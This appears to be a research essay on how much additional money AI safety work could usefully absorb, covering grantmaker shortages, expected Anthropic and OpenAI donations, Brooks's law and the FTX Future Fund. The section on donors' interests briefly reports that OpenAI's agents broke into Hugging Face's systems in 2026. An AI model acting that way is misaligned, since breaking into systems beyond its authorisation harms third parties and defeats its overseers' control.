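| Ten at once | 40.2 months | $150.3 million |

Building two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the air force from developing a poor design. But for each 1 per cent of time saved, going from two prototypes to three raises the cost by about 0.4 per cent, and going from five to ten raises it by nearly 9 per cent. No budget can bring the time below 40 months, since even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 months of development.

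The elasticity of cost with respect to time is the percentage by which a project's cost rises when it takes 1 per cent less time. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) collected data on the trade-off between time and cost for 29 new products and studied what makes this elasticity high or low. Graves (1989) reviewed the literature in *The time-cost tradeoff in research and development*. As the elasticities in Nelson's example show, a project can be cheap to speed up a little but extremely expensive to speed up a lot, so a single average would be a poor guide to the effect of an extreme budget.

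Hurrying research adds the most to its cost when each approach is unlikely to work. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied this kind of research and found that, under a variety of assumptions, the expected cost rises at an increasing rate as the expected time falls. In one example, each approach has a 5 per cent chance of working and the funder wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The cheapest plan over six periods is to try 6 approaches, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one works. The funder pays for at most 60 approaches under this plan, and for about 23 on average. Trying all 60 in the first period costs 2.6 times that average and gets the answer in one period instead of an average of nearly three.

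Trying many approaches at once would waste less if more than one success were useful. The 60 approaches would produce three successes on average, and if a problem needs only one solution, the other two add nothing. But two different methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in an AI system might both be useful. Scherer also points out that researchers working at the same time can learn from one another, which favours parallel work, although learning from finished projects favours doing them one after another.

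A valuable enough result can justify very expensive haste. The United States initially supported five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The methods' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing only the early favourite would have been risky. Someone who expects AGI within a few years could make the same case for funding many approaches to AI safety at once. The strength of that case depends on whether the extra money would fund many approaches with a real chance of success or mainly slight variations on the same few ideas.

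In the early 1960s General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Slow projects have to keep paying for buildings, managers and idle specialists, and the oil and gas investments described earlier suggest that many firms do work too slowly to minimise their costs. On Scherer and Peck's curve, too, speeding up a slow project saves money until it reaches its cheapest pace. The disagreement over whether speed costs more therefore matters most for moderate increases, and much less for a tenfold one.

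### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of an IBM operating system that was finished late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he proposed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Programmers now call this Brooks's law. One reason is that newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work.

Suppose ten programmers have four months of work left and their manager hires ten more. For three months the newcomers produce nothing, and teaching them takes up half of the original programmers' time. The team does only 15 person-months of work in those three months, leaving 25 of the original 40. All 20 people are then productive and finish the remaining work in about five weeks, so the project ends about a week later than it would have without the new staff. It also uses more than twice as much paid time. If the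 project had ten months left instead of four, the same hiring would finish it almost three months earlier.

Large teams also lose time to communication. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs in a team of ten and 4,950 in a team of a hundred. If each colleague takes up 1 per cent of everyone else's working time, ten people do the work of about nine, fifty do the work of about 25, and a hundred do the work of one. In this example, output peaks at about fifty people, and adding more reduces it.

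Managers limit the communication a large project needs by dividing people into teams. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, 495 pairs of people need to talk instead of 4,950. This works only if the project divides into parts with clear boundaries, which is hard to arrange in a hurry and harder in research, where people often find out late which parts affect each other.

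Later studies support a milder version of Brooks's law. Tarek Abdel-Hamid's simulation of software projects, published in 1989, suggested that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, analysed 58 open-source projects and found that developers in larger teams produced less per person. That is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that the extra developers slowed the projects down, because total output can rise even when output per person falls.

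Brooks's law describes adding newcomers who need teaching to one project close to its deadline, so it is a poor guide to a whole field over a whole year. A funder can start separate projects, and a year is long enough for many newcomers to become useful. Brooks's reasoning applies more directly to a large donation made in the autumn that existing organisations have to spend by December.

### Money that must be spent by a deadline

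Many US government agencies face such a deadline every September, because they lose any money they have not committed by the end of the budget year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, working paper 2013, published in the American Economic Review in 2017) examined 14.6 million federal contracts worth $2.6 trillion from 2004 to 2009. Agencies committed 8.7 per cent of the money in the last week of the budget year, 4.9 times the average for other weeks.

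Liebman and Mahoney examined 686 large computing projects, with a total budget of $130 billion, to see whether money spent in a hurry was well spent. The government rated each project from 0 to 10 on its cost, its punctuality and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. Spending on projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, and scored one point lower on average.

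Nearly half of the money committed in the last week of the year went to projects rated below the middle category, compared with 9 per cent in the rest of the year. A few very large failures account for much of that gap. Most hurried projects were fine, and when every project counts equally, the figures are 11 per cent and 6 per cent.

The lower scores came from the chief information officers' judgements. The ratings for cost and punctuality did not differ significantly, but they are less informative because agencies could reset their targets after missing them. Liebman and Mahoney found that officers who had arrived too recently to remember the September rush gave similarly low scores, so the others probably did not mark projects down simply because they remembered it.

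The study cannot separate two plausible explanations. Agencies may save their least important projects until the end of the year, in which case the problem is diminishing returns and not haste. Or officials may manage each contract less carefully because they have so many to sign. Competitive contracts with only one bidder rose by 1.7 percentage points in the last week of the year, from 20 per cent of spending, which is some evidence of time pressure.

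A one-year surge in AI spending could have a smaller effect than the September rush in federal contracting, because a funder with a whole year can hire more staff, which a contracting office cannot do for a single busy week. The effect could also be larger, because federal officials know the rush comes every year and can prepare for it, while a field whose budget suddenly multiplies may have had no warning. The study also compares ratings, which do not measure whether a poor project was worth less than nothing.

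Letting agencies carry over unspent money may be an inexpensive way to reduce the year-end rush. The Department of Justice can carry unspent computing money into later years, and it committed only 3.4 per cent of that money in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 9.3 per cent of its other contract spending. Project quality also seemed to hold up, but only one of the department's rated projects began in that week. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, letting agencies keep unspent money for two extra months produced two-thirds of the benefit of a full extra year. Donors with a large sum to give could avoid much of the worst spending by giving recipients a few extra months to spend it.

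### AI agents as extra researchers

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. They could ease the problem of training new staff, because every copy starts with the same skills. A company that has the chips can also add agents quickly, as the rapid growth in OpenAI's use of AI coding tools suggests.

How much agents speed up serial steps depends on whether those steps consist of thinking or waiting. If the two months of serial work in the ten-month project above are all analysis, and agents do it five times as fast, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 5 times to 25 times. If those months are a training run or a safety trial on human users, faster analysis leaves the maximum at 5 times.

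Suppose researchers spend half of a project working and the other half waiting for experiments. If agents made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in the survey mentioned earlier, the project would go 1.6 times as fast. Doubling their productivity would make it go 1.3 times as fast, and even infinite productivity would only double its speed. Agents might also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, which would help more, but the productivity survey doesn't measure that.

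AI agents also need coordination, and a thousand of them form almost half a million pairs. They can read each other's work much faster than people can, but someone still has to check the results. If each researcher can check the work of ten agents, a company with a hundred researchers can check a thousand agents, and it gains little from a second thousand until it trusts agents to check one another.

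Lead times have been the hardest limit to relax. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that robots could speed up construction and AI could improve project design, but called this very speculative and did not expect it to prevent a slowdown. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment were threatening even prominent projects. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that grid connections could still take years. Software agents do little to solve these problems, and they add to the demand for chips and power. A sudden increase in spending on agents would therefore achieve the most in a company that began the year with spare chips.

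## Running out of good projects and of people to choose them

Safety donors need projects worth funding and people who can identify them, though they rarely have to wait for electrical transformers or gas turbines. If either the projects or the people run out, the last dollar of a very large safety budget achieves nothing, even if chips and researchers are cheap.

People who say that AI safety has no room for more money may mean that no worthwhile projects are left. Or they may mean that worthwhile projects exist but nobody can find, vet and staff them before the year ends. A simple formula shows why the difference matters:

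c = min(P, V, S)

Here c is the field's absorptive capacity, P is the cost of all the worthwhile projects that people know how to do, V is the amount that grantmakers can vet, and S is the amount that the available staff can put to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that P is $8 billion, V is $1 billion and S is $2 billion. The field can use only $1 billion. If funders triple V by hiring grantmakers, capacity doubles to $2 billion, and staff become the limit. If P were only $1 billion, the new grantmakers would find nothing more to fund. The field would have to wait for research to produce new ideas, and money can't reliably make that happen within a year.

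### The money donors may give

Most of the new money would come from the success of two AI companies. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26 per cent of it. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have all promised shares to good causes. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

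| Source | Value of the shares | When the money could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 billion in 2025, more now | Already giving, with at least $1 billion planned for 2026 |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

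The Anthropic figures come from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and are valued in the table at the sale price of $83 a share. The value of OpenAI's stake comes from The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, and the foundation's planned spending comes from TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

If donors gave 1 per cent of the Anthropic shares to AI safety in one year, they would give about $2.5 billion, more than all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. But nobody knows how much will go to safety, or when. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided how much to give or to whom. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum amount each year. Staff can move their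 shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The value of the gifts also moves with the share price. About three and a half weeks before the listing, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at the price private investors had last paid. The sale price made the same pledge worth 40 per cent more, and a fall in the shares could erase that gain just as quickly.

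Safety funding has been growing fast without any of this. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety team | $40 million | Over $140 million | |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety, security and field-building grants | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
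| All funders on Manifund's list | | A little under $600 million | About $1.9 billion |

### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving and knew the field well, but he made the estimate in 20 minutes and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers raises the estimate to between 70 and 90.

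Besides sorting through applications, grantmakers look for gaps in the field, recruit founders to fill them and press existing groups to plan on a larger scale. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million to attempt something bigger, and they later founded a company that checks software by mathematical proof. Because a grantmaker can sometimes turn a vague idea into a project, a count of the applications on file will understate P.

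Vetting does seem to be a limit. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were probably good enough to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a team leader there who posts as lukeprog (2026) expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, all existing grantmakers together could handle between $0.9 billion and $6 billion a year. That is probably enough for the giving expected in 2026, but not for several times as much.

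Funders have found it hard to hire more grantmakers. Mendel reports that the people best suited to the work are usually researchers who don't want to give up research. Hazell adds that organisations are cautious about giving newcomers authority over large sums and lack experienced managers to supervise them. By his count, Coefficient Giving's staff for catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022 and grew by another factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years. That is growth of 26 to 36 per cent a year, whereas its AI commitments nearly tripled in 2026 alone. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists, then extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

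Some readers of lukeprog's post doubted that the shortage was so severe. Marcus Abramovitch divided roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 each, or about three typical organisations, which does not sound unmanageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was too low, because the count should include everyone who could work on safety if funded. Abramovitch was unconvinced and suggested that if money is so plentiful, some grantmakers should leave to do the work themselves. In the formula, a good researcher who becomes a grantmaker raises V but lowers S, so the move makes sense only while vetting is the tighter of the two limits.

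The blogger Scott Alexander noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in experienced members of the community, sometimes including him, as grantmakers for a month or two. He argued that if their judgement is good enough, Coefficient Giving could raise its capacity the same way. Another reader described part-time outside reviewers as the standard way to remove such a bottleneck. lukeprog replied that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly responds to applications, whereas he needs people to work out what is missing and find founders to build it, which takes far longer. His objection holds for that kind of grantmaking, but temporary reviewers could still take on the simpler applications. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for recruiting founders.

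A funder can also get more out of the staff it has. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs approval from one person besides its main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also makes much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation. That is almost as much as all its 2024 AI grants in the table above combined. In August 2026 it committed $352 million. Changes like these can raise V within months, although faster decisions presumably let through more mistakes, and some mistakes do harm.

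Recruiting people to carry out the projects may be harder. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which would make S the tightest limit. Some organisations expand quickly. Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety, received $50 million for two years, doubled in size within six months and plans to double again in the next six. But new people take time to become useful, and programmes that train them take time to grow. MATS, now a leading training programme, received its first $250,000 grant in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. It took years to reach its current size of around 100 fellows at a time.

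Charities can prepare to spend more before the money arrives. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, so a shortage of phones limits how much it can give away. KSL reports that GiveDirectly raised investment this year to build up a supply of cheap handsets. A safety group could likewise recruit managers in 2026 for grants it hopes to receive in 2028, if a donor will pay for them in the meantime.

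### PierreChuzeville's scenario

A July 2026 model by PierreChuzeville compares expected donations with an estimate of how much the field could use responsibly, given the people available. It calculates the donations by multiplying the value of the donors' shares by the fraction they can turn into cash, the fraction of that cash they give away each year, and the fraction of their giving that goes to AI safety in a strict sense.

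| Year | Funding available | What the field can use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22 billion | |
| 2027 | $0.41 billion | |
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 2033 | $6.84 billion | At least $6.84 billion |
| 2035 | $6.84 billion | $14.86 billion |

Funding available in 2028 is 31 times the 2025 amount, but the field can use only about four times the 2025 amount. PierreChuzeville expects donors to hold the resulting $20 billion backlog, release it in stages or spend it on building the field's capacity, and does not treat it as wasted.

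The sudden jump comes from an assumption that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can both start turning large shareholdings into cash in 2028. Now that Anthropic has listed, 2028 looks slightly late for its founders, who can sell some of their shares from about May 2027. The jump may therefore start a year earlier and happen in several steps.

The amounts depend on guesses about donors. In the model, the founders' shares are worth $78.3 billion and provide $3.68 billion a year for AI safety, or 4.7 per cent of their value. The founders would provide that much if, for example, they gave away 10 per cent of the shares' value each year and nearly half of the donations went to safety. If only a tenth of the donations went to safety, they would provide less than $0.8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation provides another $3.17 billion a year in the model, three times the minimum it plans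 to spend on all causes in 2026. On the other hand, the shares are now worth more than the model assumes, and its main result leaves out Anthropic's staff and the Public Benefit Fund.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more in 2026 than the model's assumed limit of $920 million, but the two figures measure different things. The model starts from $220 million for the whole field in 2025, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million, so PierreChuzeville must define AI safety more narrowly. Many of the funder's commitments also cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. If the average grant lasts two years, $1 billion of commitments pays for about $500 million of work a year. The size of the commitments also does not prove that recipients will use the money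 well.

How fast the limit rises matters as much as where it starts. In the model, capacity grows by about 50 per cent a year between 2028 and 2035, which is faster than Coefficient Giving has added staff in the past but much slower than its commitments have grown recently. PierreChuzeville offers the model as an informal tool and invites people to challenge any of its figures. It helps show which assumptions matter, but it provides no independent evidence that a limit exists.

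### What Coefficient Giving's growth shows

The best evidence against steeply falling returns comes from Mendel's post. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, and Mendel says the team thinks impact per dollar stayed about the same. (The blog The Counterfactual misattributes this passage to Hazell.) By contrast, under Cook and Corlouer's returns exponent of 0.3, increasing spending by a factor of 3.5 should reduce impact per dollar to 42 per cent of its earlier level and raise total impact by only 46 per cent.

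This judgement comes from the team that chose the grants, in a post written to attract applicants, so it counts less heavily against an exponent of 0.3 than a measurement of impact by outsiders would. Many of the 2025 grants had barely begun, so it must rest largely on how promising the projects looked. A team would be unlikely to say in such a post that its latest grants were much worse than its earlier ones, although Mendel may well be right that they were not.

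The figures also cover only one funder, while Cook and Corlouer's exponent applies to the whole field. Suppose other funders spent the same in both years and the field's total rose from $500 million to $600 million. The exponent would then predict that impact per dollar fell by only 12 per cent, which no grantmaker could detect by looking at proposals.

A third difficulty is that the team's headcount tripled along with its grants. Suppose that impact depends on both money and grantmakers' time:

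impact = money^0.3 × grantmakers^0.7

If spending rises to 3.5 times its original level and the number of grantmakers triples, impact rises by a factor of 3.1 and impact per dollar falls by only 10 per cent. If spending rises by the same amount but the number of grantmakers doesn't change, impact per dollar falls by 58 per cent, as Cook and Corlouer's exponent implies. The exponents in this formula are invented, but the example shows that Mendel's observation is compatible with steeply diminishing returns to money alone.

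Mendel's account supports the idea that vetting was the limit in 2024. Adding grantmakers apparently let the team find many more projects of similar quality, which would have been impossible if the good projects had run out. But the team still had only three grant investigators at the end of 2025, so the evidence covers a very small increase in staff. A field that needs to add a hundred investigators may have to accept less suitable people.

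Coefficient Giving's overall growth to more than $1 billion in 2026 covers a much wider range of spending. The funder treats the rising totals as a sign that it is finding many exciting opportunities. That is reasonable for an organisation that still turns down good proposals, but it has shortened its investigations, so some of the growth may reflect a lower standard of proof. It has also encouraged grantees to raise salaries and buy more compute, so spending could grow faster than the amount of research.

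### Low returns or none

Scott Alexander also named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. If he was right, why had Coefficient Giving not given them the money?

lukeprog offered several possible reasons without discussing particular groups. An organisation might want other donors so that it does not depend on one. It might have found a new use for money since its last grant, or be waiting in a queue for assessment. Or it might be able to do some good with the money, but less per dollar than Coefficient Giving requires.

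The last of these is often what funders mean when they say a group has no room for more funding. A funder's bar depends on what else the money could do, including in later years. If the bar is 10 units of good per million dollars and a project would achieve 6, the funder will turn it down, but the marginal return is still 6. A donor who must spend the money this year and has no better use for it should fund the project. Unspent money in a foundation's account is therefore only weak evidence that further spending would achieve nothing.

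There is little direct evidence that the field has run out of worthwhile projects. lukeprog says there are dozens of projects that somebody should start, including a trusted scorecard for AI companies and more independent auditors. Hazell found that a week spent on a neglected area could turn up exciting opportunities, even at an organisation that had been making grants for a decade. There is reason for caution, because both wanted more people to become grantmakers and a project that sounds good in a list may look worse once somebody works out the details. Still, it would be surprising if all these ideas were worthless.

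The disagreement over P reflects a deeper one about what would make AI safe. One commenter on Mendel's post thinks most grantmakers do not understand the hardest parts of the problem well enough to see which research might solve them. If progress depends on a few such problems that only a few people can work on, most of the projects that look good achieve little, and P may be quite small. If safety also depends on auditors, security engineers, better laws and public pressure, P could be many times larger. Counting projects cannot settle this, because the two sides would disagree about which ones to count.

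### Spending billions at once

The Counterfactual accepts that research cannot absorb billions of dollars immediately, but argues that advertising, film and politics can, because large industries already exist to spend the money. It proposes spending the rest on senior researchers' salaries, compute, prizes and an endowment, among other things. This answers the claim that donors could not spend the money, but it is harder to say whether the spending would achieve anything, and the answer varies by proposal.

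The case for spending the first few hundred million dollars is strongest in politics. The Counterfactual reports that AI companies spent $105 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for safety, spent $310,000. It also describes a $125 million election fund linked to OpenAI and a $65 million effort by Meta in state elections. Safety donors could match all three industry sums for about $300 million. Anthropic has already given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The first advocates to reach a legislator with a clear request may have considerable influence.

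It is much less clear what the next few billion would buy. Barack Obama's entire 2012 re-election campaign cost $1.1 billion. The industry could also raise its own spending in response, leaving both sides with about as much influence as before. Some of the expected money cannot go to politics. Anthropic has said the Public Benefit Fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations, and US law bars charitable foundations from supporting election candidates.

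A donor can spend almost any sum on advertising, but people's attention is limited. A 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, costs about $10 million. In theory $1 billion would buy a hundred of them, but the last ones would reach people who had already seen the others.

In film, spending can be only loosely connected with results. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews, took $713,480 at US cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets by The Counterfactual's estimate. *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media, reached 100 million households because Netflix put it on subscribers' home screens. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *The AI Doc* because cinema tickets leave out later streaming. But the difference seems to have come mainly from distribution, which a larger production budget would not necessarily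 have secured.

Reaching people is also only a step towards changing policy. In a spring 2026 poll by Yale, only 24 per cent of voters treated AI as a priority, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living, although most Americans say they want AI to have safeguards. The Counterfactual hopes that media spending can turn this mild support into votes and calls to Congress. Encouraging precedents include the television film *The Day After*, which Ronald Reagan said had affected his thinking about nuclear disarmament. But people remember that film because it was unusually influential, so it is weak evidence of the average return on a film budget. One reader proposed spending $1 million on six months of trials before asking for $100 million. The trials would be a cheap way to learn what works, but they would leave only half the year to spend the rest.

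Compute is easy to buy in moderate amounts, and safety researchers could use more of it. Its value depends on how well it can replace extra people. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of compute could more than double research effort. So a few hundred million dollars of compute might be very useful to a field short of it, while several billion would leave many chips idle unless the number of researchers also grew.

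Higher salaries would address that shortage directly. The Counterfactual puts the pay of most senior machine learning researchers at AI companies at between $500,000 and $1 million a year. At those rates, $1 billion would pay 1,000 to 2,000 of them for a year, roughly as many people as Abramovitch thinks work on AI safety now. Nobody knows how many would accept, and those who did would still need worthwhile projects and experienced colleagues. Safety groups would also have to raise the pay of existing staff to keep them. Giving 1,400 people $300,000 more each would cost another $420 million a year and add little new research.

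A donor who offers a billion-dollar prize for solving a technical problem pays only for success. The prize also needs fewer grantmakers at the start, because contestants choose their own methods. But the organisers need a test that can tell a real solution from a convincing failure, and for many problems in AI safety nobody has one. Contestants must also find the money to work until they win. The prize may attract some researchers to the problem in the year the donor announces it, but it funds no work that year.

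A donor can put any sum into an endowment immediately. This gives the field some protection if AI shares fall or donors change their minds, which matters because so much of the money depends on two companies. But the money remains savings until the trustees spend it, and to do that they will need the same projects, grantmakers and staff that the original donor could not find.

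## When additional money does harm

The last dollar spent has a negative return only if it leaves the result worse than if nobody had spent it. A donor who pays $1 million for a safety report that nobody reads has wasted the money, which is a return of zero. If two engineers gave up better safety work to write the report, the grant did harm because the field lost that work. A grant is not harmful in this sense just because the money could have done more good elsewhere.

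Extra money does harm if it pays for something dangerous or reduces what other people achieve. Damage to other people's work matters more in a field that already achieves a lot. Suppose the rest of a field does 500 units of good a year, and a new $10 million project would add 2 but has a one in ten chance of causing a scandal that makes everyone else 5 per cent less effective. The expected loss is 2.5 units, so the field would be better off without the project. If the rest of the field did only 100 units of good, the expected loss would be 0.5 and the project would be worth funding.

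### A reputation for extravagance

By early 2022 the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and funded much of the work on AI safety, had far more money than a few years earlier. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, described student groups that held weekly restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid retreats. He thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile, but he had recently had to defend it more often than the movement's ideas, and some of the complaints came from committed members.

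Spending that looks self-serving could put off people with strong moral motives, leaving the field with fewer such recruits. It might also lead journalists and officials to take the field's warnings less seriously. Rosenfeld's evidence comes from conversations, which show that some people disliked the spending but not how many stayed away because of it.

Frugality puts people off too. Evhub, a commenter on Rosenfeld's post, had once seen the movement's reluctance to spend as a sign that its members weren't serious about their ideals. Ben West, who was hiring at the time, said many more candidates asked why salaries weren't higher than why they were so high. Ryan Carey pointed out that a movement with a frugal past will contain an unusual number of frugal people, so its members may overestimate how much outsiders dislike spending.

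The harm also depends more on how spending looks than on how much it costs. One group held a conference in a grand building it had rented fairly cheaply from a charity, and people still complained about the extravagance. Spending ten times as much on computing or laboratory equipment might attract no complaints. A field could therefore avoid much of this harm by giving up visible luxuries, without reducing its total budget.

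### Applicants who want the money

A grantmaker who is good at spotting insincere applicants can still fund many of them if a larger budget attracts enough. Suppose she rejects 90 per cent of insincere applicants and half of the sincere ones. From 900 sincere and 100 insincere applicants, she funds 450 and 10, so 2 per cent of her grants go to insincere people. If news of the money brings in another 2,000 insincere applicants, she funds 210 of them in all, and their share of her grants rises to 32 per cent.

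In 2022 some members of the movement feared that these people would do more harm than simply wasting the money by keeping it. They argued that people who care mainly about their own position have reason to hide bad results and push out colleagues who might expose them. Honest people would then leave, and funders could no longer tell which projects work. The argument drew on accounts of large companies, where managers who put their own promotion first may rise faster than those who put the company first.

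Money can also lead sincere people to fool themselves. Rosenfeld describes a student who discovers that running a group devoted to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a top priority, brings pay and free travel. The student then has little reason to look for flaws in the idea. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism but were drawn by the money. This is especially worrying in a field like AI safety, where results that could correct a mistaken belief take years to appear.

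Critics of this argument replied that grants were still hard to get and that groups needed results to win more funding. Strict selection may not help much if it rewards skill at writing applications, because people then have a reason to spend weeks polishing their proposals. Follow-up grants that depend on results seem a better defence, at least where someone can check the results within a year or two.

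### Donors' interests

Much of the new safety money will come from shares in the companies whose AI systems the safety groups examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. TNW reports that Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. If the grant had come from people who owned OpenAI shares, readers would have had more reason to doubt the findings.

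A group that hopes for a large grant from AI company staff may drop a campaign to pause AI development, or avoid criticising the company, even if nobody asks it to. Other groups may do the same, until the field's public position reflects what its donors find comfortable. Governments might then dismiss even the field's sound advice as lobbying.

A change in the mix of work does not by itself make returns negative. Suppose a field spends $100 million on advocacy and $400 million on technical research, and new donors add $2 billion for research alone. Advocacy falls from 20 per cent of the total to 4 per cent, but still has its $100 million. The new money does harm only if it weakens that advocacy, for instance because the best advocates leave for research jobs or become afraid to speak, and the loss outweighs the value of the added research.

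New donors could also make the field less dependent on one large funder. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Semafor that with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Philanthropy is one alternative while governments catch up. But TNW points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the money for outside scrutiny just as the case for it grew stronger. Groups can reduce the conflict of interest by publishing how much they receive from people with large holdings in AI companies.

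### Attention that speeds up AI

Safety spending can bring powerful AI closer. Warnings about what AI might do also draw attention to how valuable it could be. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and later became one of the companies leading the race to build it. Safety research can also speed up progress. For example, safety researchers helped develop a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, which later made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

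Acceleration does more harm the more safety research the field would have done in the lost time. Suppose a surge in spending adds one unit of safety research this year but brings AGI forward by six months. If the field would have produced one unit a year in the final years before AGI, it loses half a unit and the surge still helps. If it would have produced five units a year by then, it loses 2.5 units and the surge does harm.

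No one can tell from history how much of this acceleration happened, because other companies were already working on powerful AI and might have made the same discoveries soon afterwards. Drawing attention to AI is less likely to do harm now than in 2015, because the largest technology companies already invest so heavily that another $1 billion of safety work is unlikely to alert investors to anything they have missed. Research that makes AI more useful could still speed up its development.

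### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the nearest thing to a test of very fast growth in this field. When it opened in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give up to $1 billion.

To spend large sums without a large staff, the Future Fund (2022) gave other people money to hand out. It started with 21 part-time grantmakers, most with budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. By early April it had more than 100. *Future Fund June 2022 update* (Beckstead, 2022) reported the results of the first four months.

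| Who chose the projects | Grants and investments | Total | Of which for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time grantmakers | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

(The columns do not quite add up because of rounding.)

The fund took some care to avoid harm. Staff checked the part-time grantmakers' choices mainly for possible damage, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, though they typically finished within 72 hours. The fund accepted only 4 per cent of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call. Beckstead said the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected, and that other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time they took. This is a sign that one way of giving had low returns, but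 not that it did harm. The fund had planned a fuller review for the autumn.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund shut down with it. In an open letter relayed by the exchange Binance (2022), the whole team resigned and warned that the fund might be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some people had already left their jobs to start or join projects that depended on the money. Someone later guessed that hundreds of people had made costly career changes, but nobody seems to have counted them.

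An offer of money can be reasonable when a donor makes it and still leave people worse off. Suppose someone does one unit of good a year in her present job. If she moves to AI safety, she spends the first year learning and does three units a year after that. Over five years she does 12 units of good, compared with 5 in her old job. If the funding disappears after the first year and she needs another year to find a job like the old one, she does only 3. The move gains 7 units if the funding lasts and loses 2 if it doesn't, so on average the offer does harm only if the chance of collapse is above 78 per cent.

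The collapse also affected people who had never asked FTX for money, because more groups now competed for other funders' money. This was hard on applicants, but it gave the remaining funders more projects to choose from, so it may not have reduced what the field achieved with its remaining budget.

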